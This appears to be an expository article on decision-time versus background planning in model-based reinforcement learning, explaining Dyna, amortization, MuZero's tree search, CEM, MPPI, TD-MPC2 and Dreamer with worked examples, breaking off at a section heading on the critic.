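# Planning at the moment of action versus planning trained into a policy in learned agents

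## What is the difference between planning before each action and planning in advance?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Some agents also have a model that predicts what each action would lead to, and they can plan by using it to look for good actions without trying them out. An agent can plan each time it has to act, searching through possible futures from its current situation, as chess programs do before each move. It can also plan in advance, usually during training, and store the result in a rule that later gives an action immediately. A stored rule is better suited to a robot that must correct its balance many times a second, because the robot has less time to search. Many systems combine both kinds of planning.

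### The basic terms

An agent's state is its situation at a given moment. In each state the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), gives the usual formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

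Discounting makes later rewards count for less. A reward that lies k steps ahead counts γ^k times its size, and the agent tries to maximize the sum, the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Take an agent at a fork. Left leads to room A, and the step out of A earns 4 and ends the run. Right leads to room B and then to room C, and the step out of C earns 10 and ends the run. No other step earns anything. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and going right is worth 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Right wins although its reward comes later. (A very impatient agent, with γ below 0.4, would do better by its own lights to go left.)

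A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. "Go right at the fork" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin there. A value function gives the total future reward to expect from a state, with the discount applied, and it depends on the policy: the fork is worth 8.1 to an agent that always goes right and 5.85 to one that tosses a fair coin. It is often handier to have a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a). When every action has a certain outcome, as here, the best achievable values obey a simple recursion, a form of the Bellman equation:

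Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The recursion lets a planner compute the value of a long path one step at a time.

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in reinforcement learning "world model" often means just a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, while other researchers use the term for general-purpose simulators that support causal and counterfactual reasoning. A model in the narrower, reinforcement learning sense is enough for planning. Moerland and colleagues offer a good test for whether an agent has a model at all, which they call reversible access. In the real corridor, an agent that has gone left must carry on from room A. With a model, it can go left, note the result, then start again from the fork and go right. The rules of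 chess give an agent this access just as a trained network does, so a model can be either given or learned.

### Two times to plan

An early and influential design for planning in advance is Dyna. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described it as a single process that alternates between the world and a learned model of the world. In the Dyna-Q version, the agent takes a real step, corrects its action values from the result, and records the transition in its model. It then draws several remembered transitions from the model and applies the same correction to each. Sutton's follow-up, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes this as compiling the results of planning, and adds that "no planning intervenes between perception and action." The agent chooses each action using only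 its stored values.

The field's standard textbook later contrasted the two approaches and named them decision-time planning and background planning. Alver and Precup (2022) adopt these terms in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They define decision-time planning as a computation whose output is one action for the current state. It usually runs the model forward from that state, forms local estimates of value, and discards them once the agent has acted. They define background planning as continually improving a stored value estimate with simulated experience, typically for many states at once. The agent then acts by looking up its current state. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, and model-predictive control, a method common in robotics, plan at decision time. Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy on imagined futures,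 plans in the background.

Planning in advance can continue while the agent is in use. A Dyna agent plans between its real steps for as long as it runs, and Sutton's 1990 paper uses the term "execution-time planning". The glossary in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) rightly defines background planning by its effect, as planning that does not immediately improve the agent's next decision.

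Under both styles lies one operation. Alver and Precup write any planner as a function f that takes a model m and a policy π and returns a policy π′ that is better according to m:

f(m, π) = π′

Planning before each action and planning in advance differ in when the agent plans, which states it plans for, and whether it keeps the result. A decision-time planner plans for the current state when it reaches it, then discards the improved policy after using it. A background planner plans earlier, for states it samples from the model, and keeps the improved policy. Either kind can do a little planning or a lot. A decision-time planner can try each available action in the model, follow its existing policy from there, and pick the action with the best average return, or it can search exhaustively. A background planner can run a single round of updates or continue to full convergence.

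A policy that is better according to the model m may be worse in the real environment. Alver and Precup call a model performance-contrasting for a given pair of policies if the policy that does at least as well in the model does no better in reality. They prove that if the pair consists of a lightly planned policy and one planned to convergence in such a model, the lightly planned policy does at least as well in the real environment. Extra planning with such a model therefore doesn't improve real performance and can reduce it, whether the agent plans in advance or before each action.

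Researchers use the word "planning" in different ways. Moerland and colleagues reserve it for methods that store only a local solution, which applies to states near the current one. They call a method reinforcement learning when it stores a global solution, meaning a policy or value function that covers every state. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has features of both because it searches before each move and also trains a global policy and value function. Moerland and colleagues class it, along with Dyna, as model-based reinforcement learning.

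### Amortization

Storing the result of planning is called amortizing it. The computation is done once, in training, so that a network can approximate its result with little computation at each later use. The term came to machine learning from accounting by way of statistics. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used "amortized inference" for Bayesian networks, which are models of how hidden causes produce observations. For example, a disease produces symptoms, and inference works backwards from the symptoms to the disease. A general-purpose method does this from scratch for every patient. Their algorithms learn the backward mapping in advance, so they can then find a likely explanation quickly. A year later, Gershman and Goodman (2014) brought the term into cognitive science in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*.

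Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, carried the idea over to action. They treat the choice of actions as an inference problem: supposing that the agent behaves optimally, which actions is it likely to take? An iterative method adjusts its answer to fit the present state and begins again at the next one. An amortized method adjusts the parameters φ of a function f_φ, usually a neural network, that maps any state to an answer. If L(θ; s) measures how good the answer θ is in state s, the two methods solve different problems:

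iterative: choose θ to maximize L(θ; s), for this s

amortized: choose φ to maximize the average of L(f_φ(s); s) over a dataset of states

Much of what can go wrong with a stored policy comes from training φ on an average over the states in the dataset. A network of limited size gives up accuracy in some states to gain it in others, and a state that rarely or never appears in the dataset has little or no influence on φ.

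Millidge and colleagues also classify methods by whether they produce a whole sequence of actions or one action at a time. Standard planners are iterative and produce sequences, while ordinary learned policies are amortized and produce single actions. The paper's chart listed no method that was both amortized and sequential, meaning a network that maps a state directly to a complete plan.

Amortization is broader than background planning. Q-learning, which learns action values from real experience without a world model, counts as amortized in this scheme because it also produces a function that maps states to answers. In background planning, at least some of the experience used to learn this function comes from a world model.

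### What each costs at the fork

Suppose the agent has taken each route once, so its model has five entries: left from the fork leads to A, the exit from A gives a reward of 4, right from the fork leads to B, B leads to C, and the exit from C gives a reward of 10.

A decision-time planner at the fork uses the model to simulate both branches, making two calls for the left and three for the right. It computes values of 3.6 for the left and 8.1 for the right, goes right, and discards both numbers. The next time it reaches the fork, it makes the same five calls and goes right again.

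A background planner keeps a table of action values, all zero at first, and fills it in with the recursion given earlier. If it works backwards from the exits, it needs only five calls to the model. The exit from C gets 10, the step from B gets 0.9 × 10 = 9, going right at the fork gets 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the exit from A gets 4 and going left gets 3.6. Dyna-Q in its basic form draws transitions at random, which is slower, because updating the value of going right before B has a value leaves it at zero. The transitions out of C, out of B and right from the fork must be drawn in that order, and each takes five draws on average, so the 8.1 appears after about fifteen. The left branch is shorter, so its 3.6 appears first roughly two times in three, and a policy read from the table before the 8.1 appears would then go left. Once the table contains the 8.1, the policy goes right at the fork, and using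 it takes no calls to the model.

| Calls to the model | Planning at each visit | Stored policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first visit | 0 | about 15 |
| At each visit to the fork | 5 | 0 |
| Total after 3 visits | 15 | about 15 |
| Total after 1,000 visits | 5,000 | about 15 |

In general, if training takes T units of computation, a planned decision takes p and a stored one takes c, the stored policy requires less total computation after T / (p − c) decisions. For the fork, that is 15 / 5 = 3. With a large neural network, T may be enormous, but c is a single pass through the network, and p can amount to hundreds of passes. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) likewise attributes the heavy computation of planning to running the iterative process again for every state, whereas an amortized policy maps the state directly to an action. This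 is why decision-time planning developed in board games, where a program has time to compute each move, and background planning developed in settings that require fast responses.

The fork has few enough states to list in a table, but chess has too many positions for that, so a network has to generalize from the positions in its training to new ones. In the essay *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Beren Millidge argues that this gives the two approaches different limits. Time and computing power limit a planner that searches at the moment of action, and it can use more of both on a hard position. An amortized policy depends on its training data and on how far its network generalizes. With unlimited computation, he writes, the planner finds the optimal solution, while the amortized policy finds only the best estimate that its dataset supports. A commenter replied that unlimited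 computation could also generate the dataset, which would then contain whatever a search could find. The reply seems right for a small world with a good model, such as the fork. It has less force when training covers a tiny fraction of the states the agent may meet, as is usual outside toy problems.

The two also work well together. A search can use a stored policy to choose which branches to try first, and a stored value function to estimate the value of the part of the tree it has no time to visit. Millidge notes that most methods that plan at decision time now use amortized components in one of these ways.

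### A general planner and a replaceable model

The formula f(m, π) suggests that planning and knowledge are separate parts of intelligent behaviour. At the fork, the planner follows the model's transitions, discounts and adds the rewards, and chooses the action with the larger total. All the information about the rooms is in the model's five entries, so if a programmer replaced those entries with the layout of another building, the same procedure would plan there. If capable agents work like this, a developer could correct or replace an agent's knowledge of a domain without changing its planner, and one good planner would work wherever someone could supply a good model.

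A stored policy is harder to separate from the model and rewards used to produce it. The entry "right" contains neither the reward of 10 nor the route that leads to it. During background planning, the training procedure is still separate from the model and could use a different one just as easily, but the policy it produces is fitted to one model and one set of rewards. Decision-time planners that rely on stored policies and values have some of the same problem, because those parts come from training in a particular domain.

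The view that a planner can be separated from its model gains support if a planner makes good decisions with a model it was not trained with, or if changing only the model, without retraining, changes an agent's behaviour appropriately. The view loses support if planners fail when their model is replaced, even with an accurate one, because their learned guidance no longer fits. It also loses support if networks look ahead internally in a way that mixes prediction and choice so closely that neither can be replaced separately. If a policy plays well with its search switched off, the finished agent can act without a separate planner, but this is weaker evidence against the view than it may seem, because a fully general planner might have produced that policy during training.

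## How does an agent search with its model before each action?

A planner at a fork in a corridor could simulate every route. In chess or Go, the number of possible futures multiplies with every move, so a planner has to choose which to examine. In robotics, actions are continuous, such as motor torques, so a planner cannot list every option even for its first step. Board-game programs like AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures and concentrates on the promising branches. Robot controllers often use model-predictive control (MPC), which improves a short sequence of actions as a whole, carries out the first part, and then plans again.

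### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero searches with the true rules of the game. MuZero uses nearly the same search, but it has to learn its model from play. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built the model from three neural networks:

representation: s₀ = h(observations so far)

dynamics: (r, s′) = g(s, a)

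prediction: (p, v) = f(s)

The representation function h turns recent observations into an internal state s₀, which is an array of numbers. The observations are the last eight board positions in Go, and the last 32 screen images and accompanying actions in an Atari game. The dynamics function g takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state. The prediction function f takes any internal state and returns a policy p and a value v.

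After h encodes the current situation, the search uses only g and f, and it never generates an imagined board or screen. Training doesn't require the internal state to hold enough information to reconstruct a board or screen either. MuZero's model is therefore value-equivalent, meaning that it only has to predict the rewards, values and policies that the search uses.

During its search, AlphaZero uses the rules to determine the position after each move, which moves are legal, and whether the game has ended. MuZero uses the real game only to find out which moves are legal in the current position. Deeper in the tree it has no list of legal moves, but the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past checkmate, which does little harm because the model is trained to keep predicting the same final result from there.

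### One simulation, step by step

A search begins with a tree of one node, the internal state for the current situation. The program then runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and each simulation adds one node. For every action at every node, the program keeps a visit count n, an average value Q, and a prior P, the probability that the prediction function assigned to the action. It also stores the predicted reward and next state so it computes them only once.

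A simulation opens with selection. From the root, the program picks an action, moves to the stored next state, picks again, and continues until it comes to an action it has not yet tried. At each node it picks the action with the highest score, which in simplified form is

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here N is the total number of visits to all actions at the node, and c is a constant. The Q term is larger for actions that have turned out well so far. The other term is larger for actions with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as an action's visits accumulate.

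In this example, c = 1.25 and a node with two moves has 16 visits. Move A has a prior of 0.7, 12 visits and an average value of 0.50. Move B has a prior of 0.3, 4 visits and an average value of 0.55.

A: 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 4 / 13 ≈ 0.77

B: 0.55 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 4 / 5 = 0.85

The program tries B next, although the network's prior favoured A by more than two to one. (In MuZero's full rule c grows with the number of visits, but very slowly. After 800 visits it has gone from 1.25 to about 1.29.)

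When selection reaches an untried action, the program expands the tree. It calls g once to get a reward and a new internal state, and adds that state to the tree as a leaf. It then evaluates the leaf by calling f, which gives priors for the leaf's actions and an estimate v of its value. Older tree-search programs often estimated a leaf's value by playing a quick, partly random game from there to the end. MuZero uses the network's estimate instead, so a whole simulation calls each function at most once.

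The last step is backup, in which the program carries the result back up the path. For each action along the way it adds up the m predicted rewards from that action to the leaf, and then the value of the leaf, all with the usual discount:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(m−1) r_m + γ^m v

The program then averages G into that action's Q and adds one to its visit count. A board game has no rewards before the end and no discount, so G equals v. If the new leaf under move B has a value of 0.30, B's average falls from 0.55 to (4 × 0.55 + 0.30) / 5 = 0.50. B's score is now 0.76 and A's is 0.78, so the next simulation goes to A. In a two-player game, the program evaluates each level of the tree from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, so it looks for the opponent's good replies as well as its own good moves.

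The selection rule adds an action's estimated value, Q, to a term based on probabilities, which works only if Q lies between 0 and 1. Atari scores can reach hundreds of thousands, so MuZero rescales Q using the lowest and highest values found in the search tree so far.

### From visit counts to a move

After the last simulation, the program chooses its move by the visit counts at the root. This is safer than choosing by Q, because a move with only two visits may have a high average by luck. A move usually collects hundreds of visits only if its average stays high as the search goes deeper into the replies.

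The probability of playing a move is proportional to n^(1/T), where n is the move's visit count and T is a setting called the temperature. If move A has 12 visits and move B has 4, a temperature of 1 gives A a probability of 75%, a temperature of 0.5 gives it 90%, and a temperature of 0.25 gives it 99%. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered the temperature through these three values during training, so that the agent tried a wide range of actions early on and later chose the most visited one more often. After each move, MuZero receives a new observation and searches again.

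### Training on the results of search

MuZero trains its three functions together. The program takes a position from a stored game, encodes it with h, and applies g to the next five actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares the predictions with the record:

loss = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c′‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to 5, and each ℓ measures the size of an error. The predicted reward r should match the reward u the agent received. The predicted value v should match a target z. In board games, z is the final result, and the sum has no reward term. In Atari, z is the next ten rewards plus the value the search assigned to the situation ten steps later. The predicted policy p should match π, the search's distribution of visits at that position. The final term discourages large network weights θ.

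Because of the policy term, every search also trains the network. The search starts from the network's priors and corrects them by looking ahead. Training moves the network towards the corrected priors, so the next search starts from better ones. AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero already used this loop, with the rules of the game as their model. The loop is a form of policy iteration, an old method in reinforcement learning that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In terms of the formula f(m, π) = π′, MuZero's search computes an improved policy π′ for one position at decision time, and training then stores that improvement in the network.

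For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 of Google's TPU chips for self-play with search and 16 for training the network. They also built a variant, MuZero Reanalyze, that learns more from each game by searching old positions again with the latest network. These searches supply the policy target in 80% of its updates. With 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, MuZero Reanalyze reached a median score of 731% of a human tester's, while the best earlier agent with the same amount of experience reached 431%.

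The standard version of MuZero equalled AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, without being given the rules. It also beat the previous best Atari agent, R2D2, which has no model, in 42 of 57 Atari games. Searching during play contributes much more to this strength in some games than in others. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete a long series of correct actions before earning any points. Search can only guide play towards rewards that the model predicts, and a model trained on games without rewards does not learn to predict any.

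### Tree search as a policy update

The selection rule works well, but its designers arrived at it by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximates the solution of a problem that researchers already knew from methods without a model. Those methods improve a policy in small steps. Each step raises the expected value, with a penalty for moving far from the old policy. For tree search, the corresponding problem is to find the distribution y over actions that maximizes

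Σₐ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they become more different. The penalty's weight is λ = c√N / (|A| + N), where |A| is the number of available actions. As the number of simulations N grows, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the search relies less on the network's prior and more on the values it has found.

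Grill and colleagues call the solution π̄. They proved that the selection rule always picks an action whose share of the visits is at or below its share in π̄, so the visits keep moving towards π̄. If π̄ stays fixed during the search, each action's share of the visits differs from its share in π̄ by at most (|A| − 1) / (|A| + N). With 30 legal moves and 800 simulations, this limit is 3.5 percentage points.

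In the example with moves A and B, λ is 0.28 after 16 visits, and π̄ puts 66% on A and 34% on B, a modest shift from the network's 70% and 30%. In the proof, each move's count includes one extra visit, so B has 5 visits out of 18, or 28%. This is below the 34% that π̄ gives it, so the rule picks B, as before. If the two average values stayed the same for 800 simulations, λ would fall to 0.04 and π̄ would put 58% on B, so a longer search can reverse the network's preference for A.

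The visit counts are a poor approximation when there are few simulations. A move that has just begun to look good needs many more visits before its share reflects this. With five simulations, the shares can only be coarse fractions, and the counts give no information about moves the search never tried. Grill and colleagues therefore computed π̄ directly and used it in place of the visit counts for acting, searching and training. In tests with a scaled-down MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, their version did much better than the visit-count version with 5 simulations per move, and the two became comparable from about 24. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from giving the network a better training target. With 50, most of it came from using π̄ inside the search, where nodes far from the root still have few visits.

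The experiments also included a simulated running robot, the cheetah, with six joints to control. Allowing each joint just five settings gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible actions at every step, far too many for 50 simulations to explore. The policy network therefore treats the joints separately, which reduces the effective number of choices to 30. Model-predictive control avoids this problem because it doesn't need a list of actions.

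### The cross-entropy method

An MPC planner looks for the sequence of H actions with the highest predicted total reward, where H is the planning horizon. When the model is a learned neural network, the planner usually samples many random sequences, simulates them all, and then samples new ones close to those with the highest predicted reward.

PlaNet does this in a pure form, with no policy or value network. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, trained it to control simulated robots from camera images. Its model encodes the images into a compact internal state and predicts later states and rewards from there. The model also learns to reconstruct images, which helps in training, but the planner never uses that part. To choose an action, PlaNet uses the cross-entropy method (CEM):

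1. For each of the next 12 actions, start with a normal distribution that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Draw 1,000 action sequences from these distributions.
3. Run each sequence through the model and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals, and set the means and spreads of the distributions to those of the 100.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 10 rounds, then output the mean for the first action.

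The cost of a decision follows directly:

model steps = candidates × iterations × horizon = 1,000 × 10 × 12 = 120,000

PlaNet takes 120,000 model steps per decision and MuZero takes at most 800 for a move in Go, but the two figures are not directly comparable. PlaNet's model is much smaller, and a graphics processor can simulate all 1,000 candidates in a round at once because they don't depend on each other. With 10 rounds of 12 steps, only 120 steps have to run one after another. In MuZero, each simulation depends on the results of the ones before. PlaNet still needs 30 million model steps for a 1,000-step episode of the cheetah task, where it holds each action for 4 simulator steps and so makes 250 decisions.

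PlaNet learned from very little experience. After 1,000 episodes it scored 662 on the cheetah task, while D4PG, a strong method that doesn't use a model, scored 524 after 100,000 episodes. PlaNet did worse on a task where the robot has to spin an object with its finger, scoring 700 to D4PG's 985. Hafner and colleagues also ran the same planner with the real simulator as its model, which removes all prediction errors. It scored 825 on the finger task, so a perfect model would have closed less than half of the gap to D4PG. The rest of the gap presumably came from the planner, which looks only 12 actions ahead.

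Lengthening the horizon doesn't solve this. When Hafner and colleagues varied the planner's settings on the cheetah task, again with the real simulator, scores ranged from 132 to 837. A horizon of 6 was too short, and about 8 was best. Much longer horizons did worse because a fixed number of candidates covers a smaller share of the possible action sequences as the horizon grows.

### Model predictive path integral control

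A popular alternative to the cross-entropy method is model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Williams, Aldrich and Theodorou (2015), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling*, developed it to run on a graphics processor. It starts from a current plan u, adds random noise ε to make K variations, and simulates each one to get its cost J, which is low when things go well. Every variation then has a say in the new plan, with a weight that falls exponentially with its cost. In the notation of *Sampling at Scale* (2026), with 1/λ written for its constant α:

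wₖ = exp(−Jₖ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−Jⱼ/λ)

u ← u + Σₖ wₖ εₖ

Suppose CEM and MPPI each plan for a car by trying throttle settings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the model gives these costs of 4, 2, 1 and 3. CEM, keeping the best two, averages 0.4 and 0.6 and gets 0.50. MPPI with λ = 1 averages all four, giving 0.6 about 64% of the weight, and gets 0.56. With λ = 0.1, it gives 0.6 almost all the weight and gets 0.60.

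*Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and colleagues, 2017) gives a theoretical basis for the exponential. It looks for the distribution over action sequences that minimizes expected cost plus λ times the KL divergence from a base distribution. The solution is the base distribution multiplied by exp(−J/λ), and MPPI shifts its proposals as close to this as it can. Grill and colleagues found almost the same problem in tree search, which also trades a good score against distance from a starting distribution. However, tree search measures the divergence in the opposite direction, and its penalty weakens as the search goes on.

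MPPI needs no derivatives, so its cost function can jump, for instance when a car leaves the track. Williams and colleagues used it to drive a one-fifth-scale car aggressively around a dirt circuit for more than 1,700 laps, or over 100 kilometres. The controller made 40 decisions per second, which left 25 milliseconds to sample, simulate and average candidate action sequences. A planner that searches before each action can be fast enough to control a skidding car if its model needs little compute and its simulations run in parallel.

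### Carrying out only the start of the plan

An agent using model predictive control (MPC) normally executes only the first action of its plan. It then observes the result and plans again over a horizon shifted one step forward. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. Model errors have less time to build up because each new plan starts from the state the agent actually observed.

Without replanning, an agent cannot adjust to chance events. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested world models on a task called Teleport, in which a doorway sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. The agent made a single 25-step plan with CEM and executed all of it. A plan made for one destination is right only half the time, and the best of the three main world models succeeded in 37% of cases. An agent that replanned could have checked where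 it was after the doorway and continued from there.

Most of the previous plan is still useful one step later, so some planners shift it forward by a step and start the next search from it. Hafner and colleagues designed PlaNet to discard the plan and start again from the standard distributions, to keep the search from getting stuck near an old plan.

### TD-MPC2: adding a learned policy and value

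A planner with a short horizon can miss a reward that lies just beyond it. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Q-Learning* (2020) points out that this makes the agent very short-sighted when rewards are rare, and that a value function at the end of the plan helps. At the fork from the previous section, a planner that looks only two steps ahead finds the reward of 4 on the left, worth 3.6 after discounting, and nothing on the right, because two steps take it only as far as room C, so it goes left. If it also has a stored value of 10 for room C, the right-hand route is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and it goes right.

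TD-MPC2, by Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, combines MPPI with a stored value function and a stored policy. It looks only three steps ahead. To each imagined sequence of rewards it adds the learned value of the action and state at the end:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ · Q(s₃, a₃)

In each round, the planner compares 512 sequences, 24 of which come from the learned policy, and uses the best 64 to update its proposals. It runs 6 rounds, or 8 for robots with 20 or more action dimensions, and starts from the previous plan shifted by one step. With 6 rounds and 3 steps per sequence, a decision takes 512 × 6 × 3 = 9,216 model steps, about a thirteenth as many as PlaNet uses.

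TD-MPC2's model, like MuZero's, predicts rewards and values without reconstructing observations. It also learns to predict its own encoding of the next observation, which MuZero's does not. MuZero trains its policy to match the result of the search, while TD-MPC2 trains its policy to choose actions with a high learned value, plus a bonus for randomness. TD-MPC2's planner therefore affects the policy only indirectly, through the experience it collects. The value function estimates future reward as if the policy chose every action after the end of the plan, although the agent will actually keep planning.

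Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It did better overall than Soft Actor-Critic, which has no model, and DreamerV3, which trains a policy in imagination. The advantage was largest on hard problems, such as controlling a dog with 38 action dimensions. On a task that required picking up any of 74 household objects, TD-MPC2 succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other methods failed to learn the task with the same amount of experience. On ten easier tasks where the agents worked from camera images, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 performed about equally. TD-MPC2 cannot yet handle discrete actions such as chess moves, but Hansen and colleagues suggest that MCTS could replace MPPI for these.

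Hansen and colleagues also tried changing only the planner in a finished TD-MPC2 agent that had learned 80 tasks. TD-MPC2 has five value networks, and their disagreement gives a rough measure of uncertainty. The modified planner penalized imagined sequences on which the five networks disagreed. This raised the average score from 56.5 to 62.0 with no retraining, but a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 44.1. An agent that plans when it acts has an explicit objective that a developer can adjust after training, unlike a policy network used alone.

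### Where these planners stand in 2026

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control and lists robustness, reliable deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

The search methods have changed little. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found that nearly all recent systems that plan inside a learned internal state use CEM, MPPI, gradient descent or a close variant. Gradient descent adjusts a plan by calculating how small changes to each action would affect the score. MPPI also remains common in control engineering. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) bases its controller on MPPI, and *MOSAIC* (2026) uses MPPI during robot operation to steer diffusion models, which generate robot actions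 by gradually removing noise.

Much of the recent progress has come from improving the parts around the search, such as the world model. Li and colleagues compared three world models on the video game Flappy Bird. In each case the agent planned using CEM with the same budget, predicted rewards from the model's internal features in the same way, and replanned after every action. The agent passed 100 pipes in all ten games with the researchers' own model, but never more than one pipe with either of the alternatives.

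A planner's success can depend heavily on how it scores the end of a plan. Sommer and Schilling tested the cross-entropy method (CEM) on a task in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. Many recent systems score an imagined outcome by how close the agent's internal state is to the goal's, which can mislead an agent that is near the goal but on the wrong side of a wall. On a world model called LeWorldModel, with goals 100 steps away, CEM succeeded 13% of the time with this score and 73% of the time with a learned value function. On a second world model, PLDM, the learned value function made no real difference (52% and 49%). CEM used 9,000 rollouts per decision in all of these tests. This amount of computation is one reason for developing learned planners such as Sommer and Schilling's RP1, which improve a plan using a network instead of a hand-written rule.

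### What the planners take from learned networks

Besides a learned model, the strongest of these planners depend on a stored policy and a stored value function:

| Planner | Model steps per decision | Role of the learned policy | Role of the learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, board games | up to 800 | supplies the prior for each action | evaluates every new leaf |
| PlaNet | 120,000 | none | none |
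| TD-MPC2 | 9,216 (12,288 for complex robots) | proposes 24 of the 512 sequences | scores the end of each sequence |

PlaNet plans without a learned policy or value function, but it needs a lot of computation and has no estimate of the rewards beyond its planning horizon. Hafner and colleagues proposed adding a value function as a next step.

MuZero depends on its policy the most, because a low prior can keep a move out of the search altogether. Suppose the network gives a winning move a prior of only 1%, while another move keeps an average value of 0.50. The untried move starts with a Q of 0, and after 800 simulations its score has risen only to 1.25 × 0.01 × √800 ≈ 0.35, so the program never tries it, however accurate its model of the game. During self-play, MuZero adds random noise to the priors so that it sometimes tries such moves and the network can learn from the results. A bad policy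 affects TD-MPC2 less, since only 24 of its 512 sequences come from the policy, but TD-MPC2 looks only three steps ahead and relies on its value function for everything after that.

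## How does Dreamer learn a policy from imagined futures?

PlaNet, the robot controller from the previous section, takes 120,000 model steps to choose one action. Its successor, Dreamer, has the same type of world model but plans during training. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes how Dreamer trains a policy network inside the world model. The network then chooses actions without a search. There have been three more versions of Dreamer, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, classes all four as background planning.

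The first three versions of Dreamer alternate between three activities. The agent trains its world model on stored experience. It trains a policy, called the actor, and a value function, called the critic, on futures that the model generates. It acts in the real environment and stores what happens as new training data for the model.

### The world model

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its internal state has two parts. One is a memory h, which a recurrent network updates at every step. The other is a random sample z, which represents what the current observation x adds to the memory:

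memory: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

encoder: zₜ ~ q(z | hₜ, xₜ)

predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(z | hₜ)

The encoder receives the observation, but the predictor does not. When an agent turns a corner in a maze, the encoder can encode the new corridor from the image, while the predictor outputs probabilities for what might be there. Imagined futures contain no images, so the model uses a sample from the predictor instead of one from the encoder. Other networks use h and z to predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and to reconstruct the observation.

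The training loss has three terms:

loss = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 · L_rep

L_dyn = max(1, KL(sg(q), p))

L_rep = max(1, KL(q, sg(p)))

L_pred measures errors in the reconstruction, the reward and the continuation. The other two terms measure the divergence between the predictor's distribution and the encoder's, but in each term sg ("stop gradient") holds one of the distributions fixed. L_dyn moves the predictor towards the encoder, while L_rep moves the encoder towards the predictor so that the states become easier to predict. L_rep has a small weight because an encoder that discarded all its input would produce perfectly predictable but useless states. For the same reason, both terms stop having any effect once the divergence falls below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits.

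Dreamer depends heavily on its reconstruction term, which MuZero's model lacks. Hafner and colleagues found that learning from rewards alone was not enough for the first Dreamer, and that reconstructing images worked best on most tasks. DreamerV3 also gets most of its performance from reconstruction, which does not depend on the task's reward.

### Imagined rollouts

To train its actor, the first Dreamer draws 50 stored sequences of 50 steps each and encodes them into 2,500 states that the agent actually reached. It starts a rollout from each state. At each imagined step, the actor picks an action and the model predicts the next state and reward. Each rollout lasts 15 steps, so one update uses 2,500 × 15 = 37,500 imagined steps, none of which requires generating an image.

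The agent makes 100 such updates for every real episode it collects, or 3.75 million imagined steps. An episode has 500 decisions, because the agent holds each action for two of the 1,000 simulator steps. With its original settings, PlaNet would need 120,000 model steps per decision, or 60 million per episode. The difference in running time is smaller, partly because Dreamer also computes gradients. On one graphics processor, Dreamer took about 3 hours per million simulator steps and PlaNet took 11.

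### The critic and λ-returns

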